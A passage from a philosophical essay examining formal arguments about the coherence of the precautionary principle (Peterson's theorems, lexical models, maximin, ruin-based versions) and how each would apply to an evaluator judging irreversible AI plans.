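Peterson thought this condition so weak that no advocate of precaution could reasonably reject it. The second theorem combines it with three others. *Dominance* favours an act that does at least as well as another in every state and better in some. *Total order* requires a complete ranking of acts without cycles. Peterson's *Archimedean* condition allows trade-offs between fatal outcomes and ordinary ones.

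Peterson (2007), in *The precautionary principle should not be used as a basis for decision-making*, illustrates the trade-off (Archimedean) condition with a headache, a fever and death. Suppose a treatment could lead to any of the three. If fever becomes more likely and headache less likely, the treatment gets slightly worse. The condition implies that some reduction in the chance of death would exactly make up for this. Similarly, making fever less likely and headache more likely could make up for a somewhat higher chance of death.

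Boyer-Kassem gives a numerical version, adapted from the philosopher Daniel Steel. A gamble has four possible results, +10, +5, −5 and −10, each with probability 0.25, so its expected value is zero. Shifting 0.1 of probability from +10 to +5 lowers the expected value by 0.5. Then shifting 0.1 from −10 to −5 raises it by 0.5, back to zero.

PP(δ) conflicts with the Archimedean condition because it makes the safer act better once the difference in the chance of death is large enough, however the acts compare on fevers and headaches. The Archimedean condition allows fevers and headaches to make up for that difference. Peterson regards his other three conditions as fundamental and so rejects the principle.

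But dominance and total order contribute little to this result. Boyer-Kassem observed that PP(δ) and the Archimedean condition already rest on opposite views, so their conflict is unsurprising. Peterson himself describes the intuition behind precaution as being that some outcomes are worth avoiding even if the potential benefit of risking them is "enormous". Anyone who holds that view rejects the Archimedean condition from the start. The theorem shows that such a person must accept that, past a certain point, no improvement in ordinary outcomes, however large, could justify the added risk, but it doesn't show that they are irrational.

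### Unknown outcomes and incomparable values

Boyer-Kassem raised three objections to the second theorem. The first concerns ignorance. Nobody can compare acts by their outcomes without a list of the possible outcomes, and many writers think precaution matters most when the list is incomplete. Chlorofluorocarbons are a standard example, because for decades nobody suspected they could damage the ozone layer.

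Peterson (2017) stood by the theorem in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*. Part of his answer, according to Stefánsson's *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (2018), was that comparisons of likelihood need only be possible, even if the decision-maker doesn't know how to make them. This helps with unknown likelihoods but hardly with outcomes that nobody has imagined. Stewart's version allows vague and provisional descriptions of outcomes but still needs some description, so the theorem does not apply to the principle when people know that their list of outcomes is incomplete. This does little for the principle, because Stefánsson notes that nobody had formulated a plausible and precise decision rule for that situation, cautious or otherwise.

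Another objection is that some values have no common scale. If human lives and money are not comparable, no sum of money exactly offsets a risk to life, and the Archimedean condition fails. Total order also fails, because some acts cannot be ranked. Peterson suggested adding a rule that if two options are incomparable and a person may choose one, that person may also choose the other. He conceded that the rule was controversial. In *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*, Boyer-Kassem (2017) maintained all three objections in reply to Peterson and doubted that anyone could extend the theorem to incomparable values.

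Stewart did extend it, by dropping the ranking of acts and considering only which options on a menu are acceptable. Two options can both be acceptable without being equally good. Suppose three policies can defensibly be ranked, from best to worst, as either X, Y, Z or Z, Y, X. A reasonable person might find both X and Z acceptable, since each is best on one ranking, and reject Y, which is best on neither. Peterson's suggested rule would wrongly accept Y. Likelihoods may be incomparable too.

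In this setting the trade-off condition shrinks to almost nothing. It requires only that there be at least one pair of acts, X and Y, such that:

1. both have the same possible outcomes, none of them negligibly unlikely and exactly one of them catastrophic;
2. Y is sufficiently more likely than X to end in the catastrophe;
3. Y is nevertheless acceptable when the choice is between X and Y.

Stewart's version of PP(δ) makes Y unacceptable in every such pair, so the contradiction takes two lines to prove, and defenders can no longer avoid it by claiming that values are incomparable. The proof is short because the condition, which requires at least one exception, is little more than the denial of the principle, which allows none. The theorem therefore doesn't establish which is right, but Stewart does show exactly what a defender has to deny, namely that even a single exception exists.

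Stefánsson points out that most people support research on artificial intelligence, even though they know of warnings about catastrophe, because they expect it to reduce road deaths and improve medical diagnoses. They may be wrong to support it, but they are evidently willing to accept some risk of catastrophe in exchange for these benefits.

The remaining, more technical objection rests on Boyer-Kassem's example of a leaking nuclear plant, where the security service must choose between two repairs, X and Y. With illustrative figures, there is a 30 per cent chance that both repairs would work and a 20 per cent chance that only Y would kill the repair team. There are also five other possible faults, each with a probability of about 10 per cent, that would make only X fatal. X therefore has a 50 per cent chance of killing the team, and Y has a 20 per cent chance. But Peterson's formal statement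 of PP(δ) compares only the most likely fatal case for each repair, 10 per cent for X and 20 per cent for Y, and so recommends X.

Peterson replied, correctly, that respectable decision theories can also give different answers when someone redescribes a problem, but this is a poor defence of a rule that picks the deadlier repair. Stewart's answer is better because his version adds together all the cases in which an act leads to the same outcome. Boyer-Kassem's example exposes a flaw in Peterson's formula but does not affect the conflict over trade-offs.

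### Many small steps

Most defenders of the principle accept some trade-offs because they don't want to look like absolutists. Stefánsson shows that this creates a problem for them. His trade-off condition is weaker than Peterson's. It requires only that at least one non-negligible increase in the likelihood of catastrophe can be offset, or more than offset, by better prospects in other respects.

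Steel had asked how anyone could know exactly what would offset a risk when the only available categories are rough ones such as "good", "poor" and "some evidence". The wording answers this objection because it doesn't require that knowledge. It also suits goods with no common scale. Freedom and pleasure may be incommensurable, but a life that scores ten for pleasure and two for freedom could still be at least as good as one that scores two for pleasure and three for freedom.

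Suppose that under PP(δ), one policy is better than another if its risk of catastrophe is at least five percentage points lower. Policy 0 has a risk of 1 per cent. Policy 1 has a risk of 2 per cent but brings benefits large enough to make up for the extra point. Policy 2 adds another point of risk and enough benefits to make up for it, and so on up to policy 5, which has a risk of 6 per cent. Each policy is at least as good as the one before it, so policy 5 should be at least as good as policy 0. But policy 0's risk is five points lower, so under PP(δ) policy 0 is better.

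This breaks *transitivity*, the requirement that if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. People who break it by having circular preferences can be exploited, because they would pay a little for each swap and end up with what they started with, but less money. A few philosophers reject transitivity, but it is close to indispensable for a government department.

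This formal result does the most damage to the principle as people commonly defend it. Defenders say that small increases in risk are tradable and large ones are not, but a large increase can consist of small ones. They could avoid this problem by requiring the acceptable steps to keep shrinking so that they never add up to five points, but that amounts to a limit on total risk, which is a different rule.

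### Each chemical allowed, the set forbidden

Stefánsson also examines that rule. It ranks a policy whose risk of catastrophe is within a fixed limit above one whose risk exceeds the limit, if the catastrophes are equally bad. An advocate of precaution could accept this rule and reject PP(δ), so Peterson was wrong to think that every advocate must accept it. The rule also doesn't lead to circular rankings.

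It also fails a test that Stefánsson calls *sub-alternative dominance*. If one option is at least as good as another in each of its parts, and the parts do not affect one another, it should be at least as good overall. Someone who would rather live in Boston than Miami in every season should prefer Boston overall. The test does not apply when the parts affect one another. For example, a person might enjoy a few drinks on any given evening without wanting to drink every evening, because the harm from each drink depends on the others.

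Suppose a regulator will accept a risk of catastrophe of up to 1 in 1,000. Twenty useful farm chemicals come up for approval, each carrying a separate risk of 1 in 10,000. Each would pass on its own, but together they carry a risk of almost 2 in 1,000, so the regulator must reject the set. The chemicals don't react with one another, and the twentieth adds practically the same risk as the first.

A lift's weight limit also allows each passenger alone but not all of them together. That limit is rational because the last passenger adds more danger than the first, when the load is already near the point where the cable gives way. The chemicals have no such breaking point, only a limit that the regulator set.

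This result doesn't refute the principle in the way that circular preferences would, and Stefánsson doubts that it counts as an inconsistency. His objection is practical. A regulator who wants to respect the limit cannot judge each chemical when a farmer applies to use it, but has to consider at once every chemical for which anyone might ever seek approval. PP(δ) has the same defect, in addition to its trouble with transitivity.

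For a system that judges AI plans one at a time, the problem would be severe. Suppose an evaluator approves a thousand plans a day, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a permanent catastrophe. Any sensible limit on the risk of a single plan would allow all of them, but after a year the chance that at least one has caused a catastrophe would be about 31 per cent. Real plans also interact, so the total risk could be higher.

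The evaluator could keep a running total of risk and refuse further plans once it reached an annual limit. That would control the overall risk, but approval would then depend on when a plan was submitted. A trivial plan in January might use up part of the limit that an important one needed in December, and avoiding this would require the foresight that Stefánsson thinks regulators lack. Alternatively, the evaluator could assign each plan a penalty proportional to its risk and approve it only if its benefits exceeded the penalty. Small, independent risks add up almost exactly, so judging plans singly and together would give nearly the same answer. But this method trades risk against benefit, which a veto is meant to prevent.

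A veto on every plan with any chance of irreversible harm would avoid the problem of small risks accumulating, because the approved plans would carry no such risk. But it would also block almost every important plan, since hardly any have zero risk.

### Catastrophe first, everything else second

Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches, and later Steel and Bartha, responded to the charge of incoherence by openly giving up the trade-offs. In their model, avoiding catastrophe has lexical priority over everything else, so other considerations only break ties, just as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when their first letters match. Stefánsson's *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle* describes and criticises the model.

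The model gives every outcome two scores. The first, *u*₁, is −1 if the outcome is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. The second, *u*₂, measures ordinary costs and benefits. For an act A and possible states *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, the expected scores are

EU₁(A) = Σ *u*₁(A & *s*ᵢ) × *p*(*s*ᵢ | A)

EU₂(A) = Σ *u*₂(A & *s*ᵢ) × *p*(*s*ᵢ | A)

where *p*(*s*ᵢ | A) is the probability of state *s*ᵢ if someone chooses A. Since *u*₁ is only ever −1 or 0, EU₁(A) is just the probability of catastrophe with a minus sign. The rule is to choose B over A if

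EU₁(B) > EU₁(A), or

EU₁(B) = EU₁(A) and EU₂(B) > EU₂(A).

Under this rule, the decision-maker first minimises the probability of catastrophe and then maximises ordinary expected utility among the options that tie. If there is a sharp line between catastrophes and other outcomes, the resulting preferences are never cyclic. The rule also avoids Sunstein's paralysis, because when every option carries some risk of catastrophe, it selects the one with the least instead of forbidding them all.

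The lexical model satisfies every standard axiom of expected utility theory except *continuity*. Under continuity, a high enough chance of something better can justify some risk of any outcome, however bad. This does not hold for catastrophes in the lexical model, so the model also violates Peterson's Archimedean condition.

In the case of the thousand and the million deaths, the acts tie on the first score, and Y does better on the second if that score counts deaths. But the model still has the strange implication that a 50 per cent chance of a million deaths is preferable to a 51 per cent chance of a thousand. Steel and Bartha's version can do better because it allows for several equally bad catastrophes and minimises their expected number, so a million deaths could count as a thousand catastrophes instead of one.

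The defence of the model is largely practical. Officials facing a possible disaster often lack the precise probabilities and values needed for a full calculation, and a simpler rule may give them better results. Stefánsson accepts this possibility, though he finds it very hard to believe that the true ranking of prospects has the model's structure.

### One more patient in intensive care

His objection concerns the line between catastrophe and lesser harms. He imagines a government deciding whether to lock down early in the Covid-19 pandemic. It has decided that 1,000 patients needing intensive care would be a catastrophe. The economists agree that not locking down would save billions of dollars, and the health experts agree that it would put at most 999 people in intensive care. The government is about to decide against a lockdown when another expert, whom everyone considers the least trustworthy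 of the group, predicts 1,000.

There is some chance that he is right, so staying open now carries a risk of catastrophe that locking down does not. Under the lexical rule, no economic gain could justify that risk, even though it depends on a single extra patient predicted by an unreliable expert.

A defender might reply that 1,000 is special because the hospitals have 999 beds, so the thousandth patient would force doctors to choose whom to treat. But only one person would go without care, so each patient would face an average risk of 1 in 1,000. That would be a tragedy for the person left untreated, but it can't explain why a large enough benefit could outweigh harm to 999 patients but not to 1,000.

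The government could instead treat the line between acceptable and catastrophic outcomes as vague, so that one more patient never moves a policy across it. Suppose each policy in a series puts one more person in intensive care than the one before, but brings in enough extra money to more than make up for it. Each policy is then better than the one before. But the last policy puts, say, 5,000 people in intensive care, which everyone agrees is a catastrophe, so no amount of money can make it better than the first. The government's preferences therefore form a cycle, which the lexical model was supposed to prevent.

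The last possibility is to admit a grey area in which it is unclear whether one policy should be preferred to the next. If the government may then choose either, circular choices are again permissible. If it may choose neither, it is paralysed, because it must either lock down or stay open. Stefánsson calls this a *trilemma*: the rule gives extreme importance to the smallest difference, permits circular choices, or leads to paralysis.

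Permission to choose either policy seems the least damaging of these. A government that is allowed to cycle through policies doesn't have to, and it can avoid doing so by remembering where it started. Stefánsson objects that the ranking of public policies should depend on the policies, not on the history or will of whoever is choosing. That is a reasonable requirement for a theory of value, but it is less pressing for a rule of thumb that ministers use.

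The law also draws sharp lines, such as the birthday that decides whether someone may vote. People tolerate these lines because the difference between the two sides is modest. Under the lexical rule that difference is unlimited, so an official who uses the rule should first check whether any option lies close to the line.

Some catastrophes may not need an arbitrary line. Either humanity goes extinct or it doesn't, and coming close is a different kind of outcome from going over the edge. With extinction as the only catastrophe, there is no thousandth patient to argue about, and the intensive-care version of the trilemma does not arise. (A referee of Stefánsson's paper doubted even this, on the grounds that extinction may matter because of how many people ever live, which is a matter of degree.)

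Probability comes in degrees, however. Before CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, started the Large Hadron Collider in 2008, a few critics warned that it might create a black hole and end humanity. CERN's safety review found no danger, since nature had already produced such collisions many times. Stefánsson agrees that the experiment was justified but doubts that anyone could be absolutely certain it was safe. If the critics' arguments raised the probability of disaster at all, the lexical rule required CERN to abandon the experiment, however much physicists might have learned from it.

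CERN could have ignored probabilities below some tiny threshold, but then one more dissenting professor might raise the estimate just above it. This would create the same trilemma, with professors in place of patients. Stefánsson admits that this version is less troubling, and that defenders of the model might simply accept that any real chance of extinction takes priority, as some people willingly would.

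An irreversibility veto may not be able to avoid this problem in the same way, because irreversibility usually comes in degrees. Boyer-Kassem notes that "irreversible" can mean that nobody can restore the original state ever, or within a period that matters to human beings. On the second reading, someone has to choose the period. If the limit is 100 years, the veto would permit felling a forest that takes 99 years to grow back and forbid felling one that takes 101, whatever the benefits.

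*Reasonable Precaution or Unjust Discrimination?* (Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne 2025) generalises the lexical model to moral choices, with traditional expected utility theory as a special case. The motivating example, from a working paper (Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne 2023), is the exclusion of men who have sex with men from giving blood because HIV is more common in that group. The rule protects patients but may be discriminatory, so the model allows for ethical catastrophes too. Stefánsson's question about the neighbouring case will arise wherever such a model draws a sharp line through a harm that comes in degrees.

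### Caution in beliefs or as a tie-breaker

Peterson still wants caution, but he proposes using it to decide what to believe and then choosing in the ordinary way. His example is a drug trial in London in March 2006, in which six healthy volunteers became critically ill after receiving an antibody called TGN1412. If the researchers had assumed that the drug was dangerous until they had evidence of its safety, they might have given it to one volunteer at a time.

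Cautious beliefs do not violate any of Peterson's conditions on choice, but they can still distort decisions. Peterson says that mistaking a safe substance for a hazardous one is seldom disastrous, but it might be if the substance is a medicine that could end an epidemic.

Stewart offers another way to combine caution with trade-offs, a two-stage rule called E + Γ for people who cannot settle on one set of probabilities but can rule some out. The first stage keeps every option that has the highest expected utility on at least one of the remaining sets of probabilities. The second stage finds each surviving option's lowest expected utility across those sets and selects the option for which it is highest. This second stage is a form of maximin applied to expected utilities instead of outcomes. Stewart's rule reverses the order of the lexical model by considering trade-offs first and then using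 precaution to choose among the surviving options.

Suppose a town expects one flood, which may come from the river or from the sea. The probability that it comes from the river is between 10 and 80 per cent. A river wall would save ten houses from a river flood and none from a sea flood, and a sea wall would do the opposite. Low walls on both sides would save four houses either way.

Whatever the probability, one of the full walls saves at least five houses on average, so the low wall is never the best option and the first stage of E + Γ eliminates it. In its worst case, the river wall saves one house on average, while the sea wall saves two, so E + Γ selects the sea wall. Many cautious people would have preferred the low wall, which is guaranteed to save four houses.

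A tiny difference can also change which option this rule selects. If the low wall protected five houses, it would tie for best when the two kinds of flood were equally likely, so it would pass the first stage and win the second. If it protected an average of 4.99 houses, it would be eliminated at the first stage. Stewart acknowledges that some people will object to any strict ordering of this kind because they think a vast gain in safety should be worth some loss elsewhere, and vice versa. As far as he knows, nobody has yet stated that view precisely and coherently.

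When there is a single agreed set of probabilities, E + Γ reduces to maximising expected utility, and the precautionary stage has no effect. This makes the rule awkward for judging AI plans, because a planner that supplied one confident forecast would face no extra caution, however permanent the effects of its plan. An evaluator using the rule would need its own range of credible forecasts and could not simply take that range from the planner.

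## Which weaker versions are defended, and do they rule anything out?

The formal results count most strongly against rules that forbid accepting a risk of catastrophe for the sake of anything else. Most philosophers who still defend the precautionary principle want a weaker version. Critics reply that a version strong enough to forbid anything interesting is absurd, and that a sensible version is either empty or repeats what good regulators already do. Steel wrote in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that nobody had yet answered this dilemma adequately.

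Defenders have tried to answer the critics in four main ways. They have read the principle as a limit on arguments, required each precaution to pass the principle's own test, confined the principle to the worst threats, and turned it into a comparison of the harm different mistakes would do.

### An argument that officials may not use

On the mildest reading, the Rio Declaration only stops people from using scientific uncertainty as an argument against protection. Sunstein called such versions a truism, and the political philosopher Catriona McKinnon objected that a government could comply forever with a principle that merely permits precautions and never take any. In *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle*, Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar (2023) give the 1990 Bergen ministerial declaration as an example. They read it as only stopping uncertainty from blocking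 protective measures, without requiring or justifying those measures. They contrast it with the moderate wording used by UNESCO and the European Commission, under which a possible severe and irreversible harm is itself a reason to act, though not one that outweighs every other consideration.

Steel replies that the mild principle governs how officials decide, even if it doesn't tell them what to decide. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he reads it as forbidding any decision method that leads to inaction whenever a serious threat is uncertain. Standard cost-benefit analysis multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability. Suppose a pesticide may be doing $2 billion of damage by killing bees, and a ban would cost $100 million. The ban would break even at a 5 per cent probability of damage. If scientists cannot say whether the probability is 1 per cent or 50, the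 calculation has no result and the pesticide stays on sale. Uncertainty has then caused the inaction, even if no official gave it as a reason.

How much this excludes depends on whether the usual methods actually fail to give an answer. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, points out that a range of benefits is sometimes enough to decide. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits lie between $150 million and $5 billion, officials should go ahead, whatever the probabilities within the range. That doesn't help with the bees, because the expected damage could be well below the cost of the ban or well above it.

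Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, goes further by arguing that officials always have probabilities, even if they don't admit it. Anyone who crosses a road has in effect judged the danger to be small. An official who leaves the pesticide on sale has made a similar judgment, and would do better to write the probability down and improve it. If that is right, cost-benefit analysis never has to stop for lack of data, and Steel's principle rules out only the decision to stop it for that reason.

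That would still be a constraint. Until 2023, the White House guidance on regulatory analysis suggested that agencies short of data might consider deferring a decision until they had studied the problem further, though it warned that delay has costs too. Under Rio, an agency that faced a serious threat and had a cost-effective remedy could not defer just because it was short of data.

So the mild principle rules some things out, but it leaves most of the decision open. The philosopher Colin Klein, commenting on a proposal to extend precaution to animals that might be sentient, accepted Steel's reading and concluded that laws based on it would probably be coarser than anyone would like.

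The mild principle's effect on the evaluation of an irreversible plan depends on the evaluator's default. If the evaluator approves every plan unless someone shows that it would do lasting damage, Rio has force, because it excludes the argument that nobody has shown such damage. If the evaluator already refuses plans when in doubt, Rio adds nothing to the case against them and may even help some through. For example, vaccinating a whole population against a virus that might turn deadly can't be undone, but it is a protective measure, so the evaluator could not reject it merely because the danger from the virus was unproven.

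### A precaution that passes its own test

Steel also defends a more demanding principle. Like Sandin and Manson, he thinks each version combines a harm, a level of evidence and a remedy, and he adds two conditions. *Consistency* requires that a version not condemn the same precaution it recommends. *Efficiency* requires officials to choose the cheapest precaution that the version can consistently recommend.

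Consistency is meant to prevent Sunstein's paradox, in which the same principle both required and forbade a lower arsenic limit. To avoid the paradox, Steel sets a safety target, counts any failure to meet it as the harm, and then chooses the least demanding standard of evidence under which the principle gives advice that officials can follow.

Boyer-Kassem quotes a version that calls for phasing out or severely restricting an activity if it could lead to catastrophe by a scientifically plausible mechanism. Burning fossil fuels meets that description. A steady cut in emissions passes the consistency test if no comparable mechanism leads from the cut to a catastrophe. A ban on all coal, oil and gas from next month fails it, because food would stop reaching the cities. This version therefore rules out both doing nothing and banning fossil fuels immediately. Efficiency then requires choosing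 the cheapest steady programme that would meet the target.

Munthe (2015), in *Precaution, Bioethics and Normative Justification*, admires Steel's theory but doubts that the two conditions offer much guidance. He argues that they test individual precautions, not versions of the principle. A version that condemned every option would break neither condition, because it would never justify any precaution.

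Munthe's more serious complaint is that choosing between versions of the principle means deciding how much safety is worth, an ethical question that Steel hoped to leave aside. Suppose one version aims to keep the yearly risk of death from a chemical below 1 in 10,000, which costs $5 million, and another aims for 1 in 10 million, which costs $5 billion. Both can be consistent, and each can select the cheapest measure that meets its target. Munthe seems right, because Steel's procedure starts from a safety target and his conditions do not determine what that target should be.

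The standard of evidence is also a problem. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, observe that the more evidence a regulator requires before treating something as a threat, the less useful the principle is when evidence is scarce, which is when people want it. Steel also requires every version to satisfy the mild principle, so he can reject a standard so high that it can never be met under uncertainty. A workable standard must be high enough to avoid self-contradiction and low enough to be met when evidence is scarce. Such a standard may not exist if the remedy is nearly as dangerous as the threat and scientists understand both equally badly.

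The economist Alan Randall uses the same three elements as a sliding scale, so stronger evidence of a more serious threat justifies a more potent remedy. He thinks a remedy should both protect against the threat and produce evidence about it. The more evidence a remedy is likely to produce, the less evidence officials need before using it, and the smaller the threat can be. For example, growing a new crop in a few isolated fields for three seasons protects the neighbouring farms and shows how far the pollen travels, whereas a permanent ban protects them without producing any evidence. Slight evidence of danger might therefore justify the field trial, while a ban would need much more.

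Randall's approach addresses Holm and Harris's complaint that precaution prevents the experiments that could show whether something is safe. But he adds his principle to ordinary risk management and weighs it against other moral, political and economic considerations, so he doesn't expect it to settle a decision by itself.

Under Steel's conditions, someone judging an irreversible plan would have to apply the same test to refusing it. If refusal could lead to catastrophe by an equally plausible mechanism, the version of the precautionary principle that rules out the plan also rules out the refusal, and so cannot justify it. The irreversibility veto exempts refusals from this test.

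The evaluator would also have to look for precautions that sacrifice less than refusing the plan. Turner and Hartzell distinguish four kinds of precaution: abstaining from an activity, making harm less likely, limiting its size, and preparing in advance to repair it. Irreversible harm rules out full repair, but the other three remain. The planner might try the scheme in one town first, or leave the permanent step until last. An AI planner can redraft a proposal quickly, so changes like these would often sacrifice less than abandoning the plan, and refusal would then fail the efficiency condition. Randall's scale also favors a trial in one town over refusal, because the trial produces evidence and refusal usually doesn't.

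### When to assume the worst

Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, is hard to defend as a general policy. Suppose one option is worth 7 if things go well and 6 if they go badly, and another is worth 15 or 5. Maximin favours the first because its worst outcome is 1 point better, even if things are 99 per cent likely to go well, in which case the second would be worth 8 points more.

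The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore restricted it. In an article of 2006, he imagined a choice between option A, which brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B, which brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If nobody knows the odds, B is clearly the sensible choice. Gardiner proposed that maximin is reasonable under four conditions, the first three of which he took from John Rawls's theory of justice:

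1. Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. The decision-makers care little about what they might gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The threats are realistic.

McKinnon applies maximin to climate change on grounds of justice. If people take precautions that prove unnecessary, they will have wasted money they could have spent better. If they take no precautions and the worst happens, survival on Earth may become very difficult. She argues that precautions are right whatever the probability of the second outcome, because it would be so much more unjust to the worst-off.

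The second condition is the hardest to meet. Gardiner thought that climate policy met it because the cost of stabilising emissions, though large, was manageable for the world economy. Sunstein finds this implausible because eliminating the worst case would require enormous immediate spending and make energy much more expensive. This would probably cause unemployment and poverty, which people care about a great deal. The economist Jonathan Aldred instead takes the condition to mean that the gains may be valuable, but the bad outcome is so terrible that no gain could make up for it. That makes the condition easier to meet, but it brings Gardiner's principle close to the lexical model, with the same difficulty of deciding where catastrophe begins.

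The philosopher Greg Bognar argues that the restricted rule is redundant. He suggests treating all the outcomes as equally likely and maximising expected utility. Suppose a gamble would either gain 100 or lose 1,000, and declining it changes nothing. At equal odds, the gamble is worth −450 on average, so declining is the right choice under both Bognar's rule and maximin. When there are two possible outcomes, Bognar's rule favours the cautious option whenever it saves more in the bad case than it gives up in the good one. Gardiner's second and third conditions more or less ensure that it does. Bognar's rule also applies whenever those conditions fail.

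But Bognar's rule and maximin agree only when the outcomes are listed in a suitable way. Suppose a promoter of the gamble describes 19 different ways to gain 100 and one way to lose 1,000. If the 20 outcomes are treated as equally likely, their average value is +45, so the gamble should be accepted under Bognar's rule but still declined under maximin. Sunstein calls the assumption of equal odds essentially arbitrary, and Sven Ove Hansson uses the term *tuxedo fallacy* for the wider mistake of treating the world as if its odds were known, as they are in a casino. Bognar needs a reason to prefer one list of outcomes to another, and under real uncertainty there may be none. Stefánsson counts Gardiner among the writers whose rules can conflict with standard cost-benefit analysis, which they could not do if they merely repeated it.

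Phillips-Robins attacks maximin with the example of a drug that would save thousands of people from heart disease. Experts see a 0.001 per cent chance that the trials missed a serious long-term danger to the millions who would take it. Maximin rules out the drug, which is plainly wrong. But the example fails as an objection to Gardiner, because the experts have a probability, so his first condition isn't met.

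Phillips-Robins would answer that the first condition is never met, since every choice reveals a probability. Sunstein disagrees, pointing out that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, and nobody would base policy on those. Both have a point. Regulators who decline to estimate a probability are still guessing, but a probability inferred from a guess is no more reliable than the guess itself. Sunstein accepts, though, that complete uncertainty is rare. Regulators can often say that a risk lies between, for example, 1 and 5 per cent, so Gardiner's principle applies to few cases.

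Even in those cases, Sunstein worries about the expense. He imagines a society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability and as many lesser disasters, some of them 90 per cent likely. Removing any one of these hazards is expensive. If the society follows maximin, it spends everything on the catastrophes and has nothing left for the disasters that are very likely to happen.

Gardiner could reply that people in this society would care very much about what they were giving up, so his second condition fails and his principle doesn't apply. That avoids the bad result, but critics could then call the principle trivial. If maximin applies only when being cautious means giving up almost nothing that anyone values, hardly anyone needs persuading to be cautious.

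Sunstein therefore suggests comparing how much worse the worst case is than the alternative with what people would lose by avoiding it. Suppose a new technology might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or a net loss of $10 million, and nobody can say which is more likely. Maximin would require a ban, but most regulators would sensibly allow the technology. If the possible gain were $10 million and the possible loss $2 billion, a ban would look right, even with the probabilities still unknown. The comparison requires a rough common scale for the outcomes, but it doesn't need the second condition to hold completely. Sunstein offers no rule for the hardest cases, in which the possible gain and the possible loss are both vast, though he considers strong protective measures reasonable when waiting to learn more would be imprudent.

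There is also some doubt about whether maximin is the cautious rule at all. Hansson put numbers on his example of the dying lake, where the death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm that iron acetate does to animals drinking the water counts as −5:

| | Only treatment saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

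Under maximin, the right choice is to do nothing, because its worst outcome is −12 and the worst outcome of treatment is −17. The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer *minimax regret*, which compares each result with the best that anyone could have achieved in the same circumstances. By this rule the lake should be treated, because adding iron acetate is never more than 5 points worse than the alternative, while doing nothing can be 7 points worse. Hansson stands by maximin because he thinks precaution means avoiding the worst case. But in the worst case here, the lake is doomed either way, so following maximin means giving up the chance to save it in order to spare some animals if it can't be saved. A rule for judging AI plans could go wrong in the same way if it ruled out a rescue because a failed attempt would add a little harm.

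Under Gardiner's principle, an evaluator would have to establish all four conditions before refusing an irreversible plan because of its worst case. The principle would not apply if the planner had supplied trustworthy probabilities, or if the plan's benefits mattered a great deal. A veto that applies regardless of expected benefits ignores the second condition. But that condition is easier to meet when there are many plans to choose from. If a reversible plan would achieve 95 per cent as much, the evaluator gives up little by insisting on it.

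### Ruin and imaginary catastrophes

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, would apply the principle only when harm could spread through a whole system and end in total, irreversible ruin, such as human extinction. In those cases, whoever proposes an activity must show with near-certainty that it is safe. For other risks, they consider ordinary cost-benefit analysis good enough. They leave most questions about nuclear power to ordinary analysis, because the harm from an accident is comparatively limited and well understood. They would put severe limits on genetically modified crops, because they see a risk of harm to the whole planet.

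One of their arguments is that small risks of ruin add up with repetition, as they did for the evaluator approving a thousand plans a day. After 10,000 exposures to a 1 in 10,000 risk, the chance of ruin is 63 per cent, and after 50,000 it is over 99 per cent. They conclude that society must treat any genuine risk of ruin as if ruin were inevitable.

The arithmetic is right, but it supports a conclusion about repeated exposure. A single exposure still carries a risk of 1 in 10,000. Repetition also need not lead to ruin. If each exposure were half as dangerous as the one before, the total risk would never exceed 2 in 10,000. The argument is strongest against a decision-maker who repeatedly faces the same choice with no prospect of the risk falling, as that evaluator might.

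Taleb and colleagues also argue that ruin is infinitely harmful. They measure harm by how much is destroyed and for how long, and ruin lasts for ever. Even a tiny probability of ruin would therefore outweigh any finite benefit. But if ruin is infinitely harmful, an option with a 1 per cent chance of it has the same infinite expected harm as an option with a 50 per cent chance, so the calculation gives no reason to prefer the first. Refusing to act also leaves some chance of ruin, from a pandemic or an asteroid, for example, so its expected harm is infinite too. And if harms are infinite because they last for ever, permanent benefits such as the eradication of a disease should be infinite as well. Phillips-Robins adds that people accept small risks of their own death for the sake of other things, so they evidently don't treat death as infinitely bad.

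Limiting the precautionary principle to ruin can be defended without assuming that ruin is infinitely bad. The limit replaces the question of how likely the harm is, which may be unanswerable, with the question of whether the harm would spread, which scientists can often study in advance. Before 2008, banks had become so dependent on one another that a failure in one could bring down others, and an observer could have noticed this without predicting which bank would fail first.

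Still, threats are hard to classify this way. Sunstein says genetically modified crops now look badly out of date as an example of a danger that calls for maximin, which is awkward for a principle whose main application is these crops. He also notes that strict regulation of the crops could deprive very poor people of cheap, nutritious food.

An evaluator following Taleb and colleagues would not refuse a plan merely because it was irreversible. Felling an ancient wood is permanent, but the harm is local, so the evaluator would weigh it against the benefits. The evaluator would approve releasing an organism that copies itself and can't be recalled only if they were nearly certain it was safe. This rule covers fewer plans than a veto on all irreversible ones, but it is almost as strict about the plans it does cover.

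A rule about catastrophe also has to specify which possible catastrophes count. Neil Manson considered a "catastrophe principle", under which the bare possibility of a catastrophic effect requires precaution. Turner and Hartzell explain that he compared it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because disbelief might bring eternal punishment. But for all anyone knows, there is instead a God who rewards people for following the evidence and punishes those who believe out of fear. Similarly, anyone can imagine a precaution leading to disaster. Banning a pesticide, for example, might ruin a farmer whose daughter would have discovered a vaccine. If such bare possibilities count, even a principle limited to catastrophes forbids every option and faces Sunstein's paradox.

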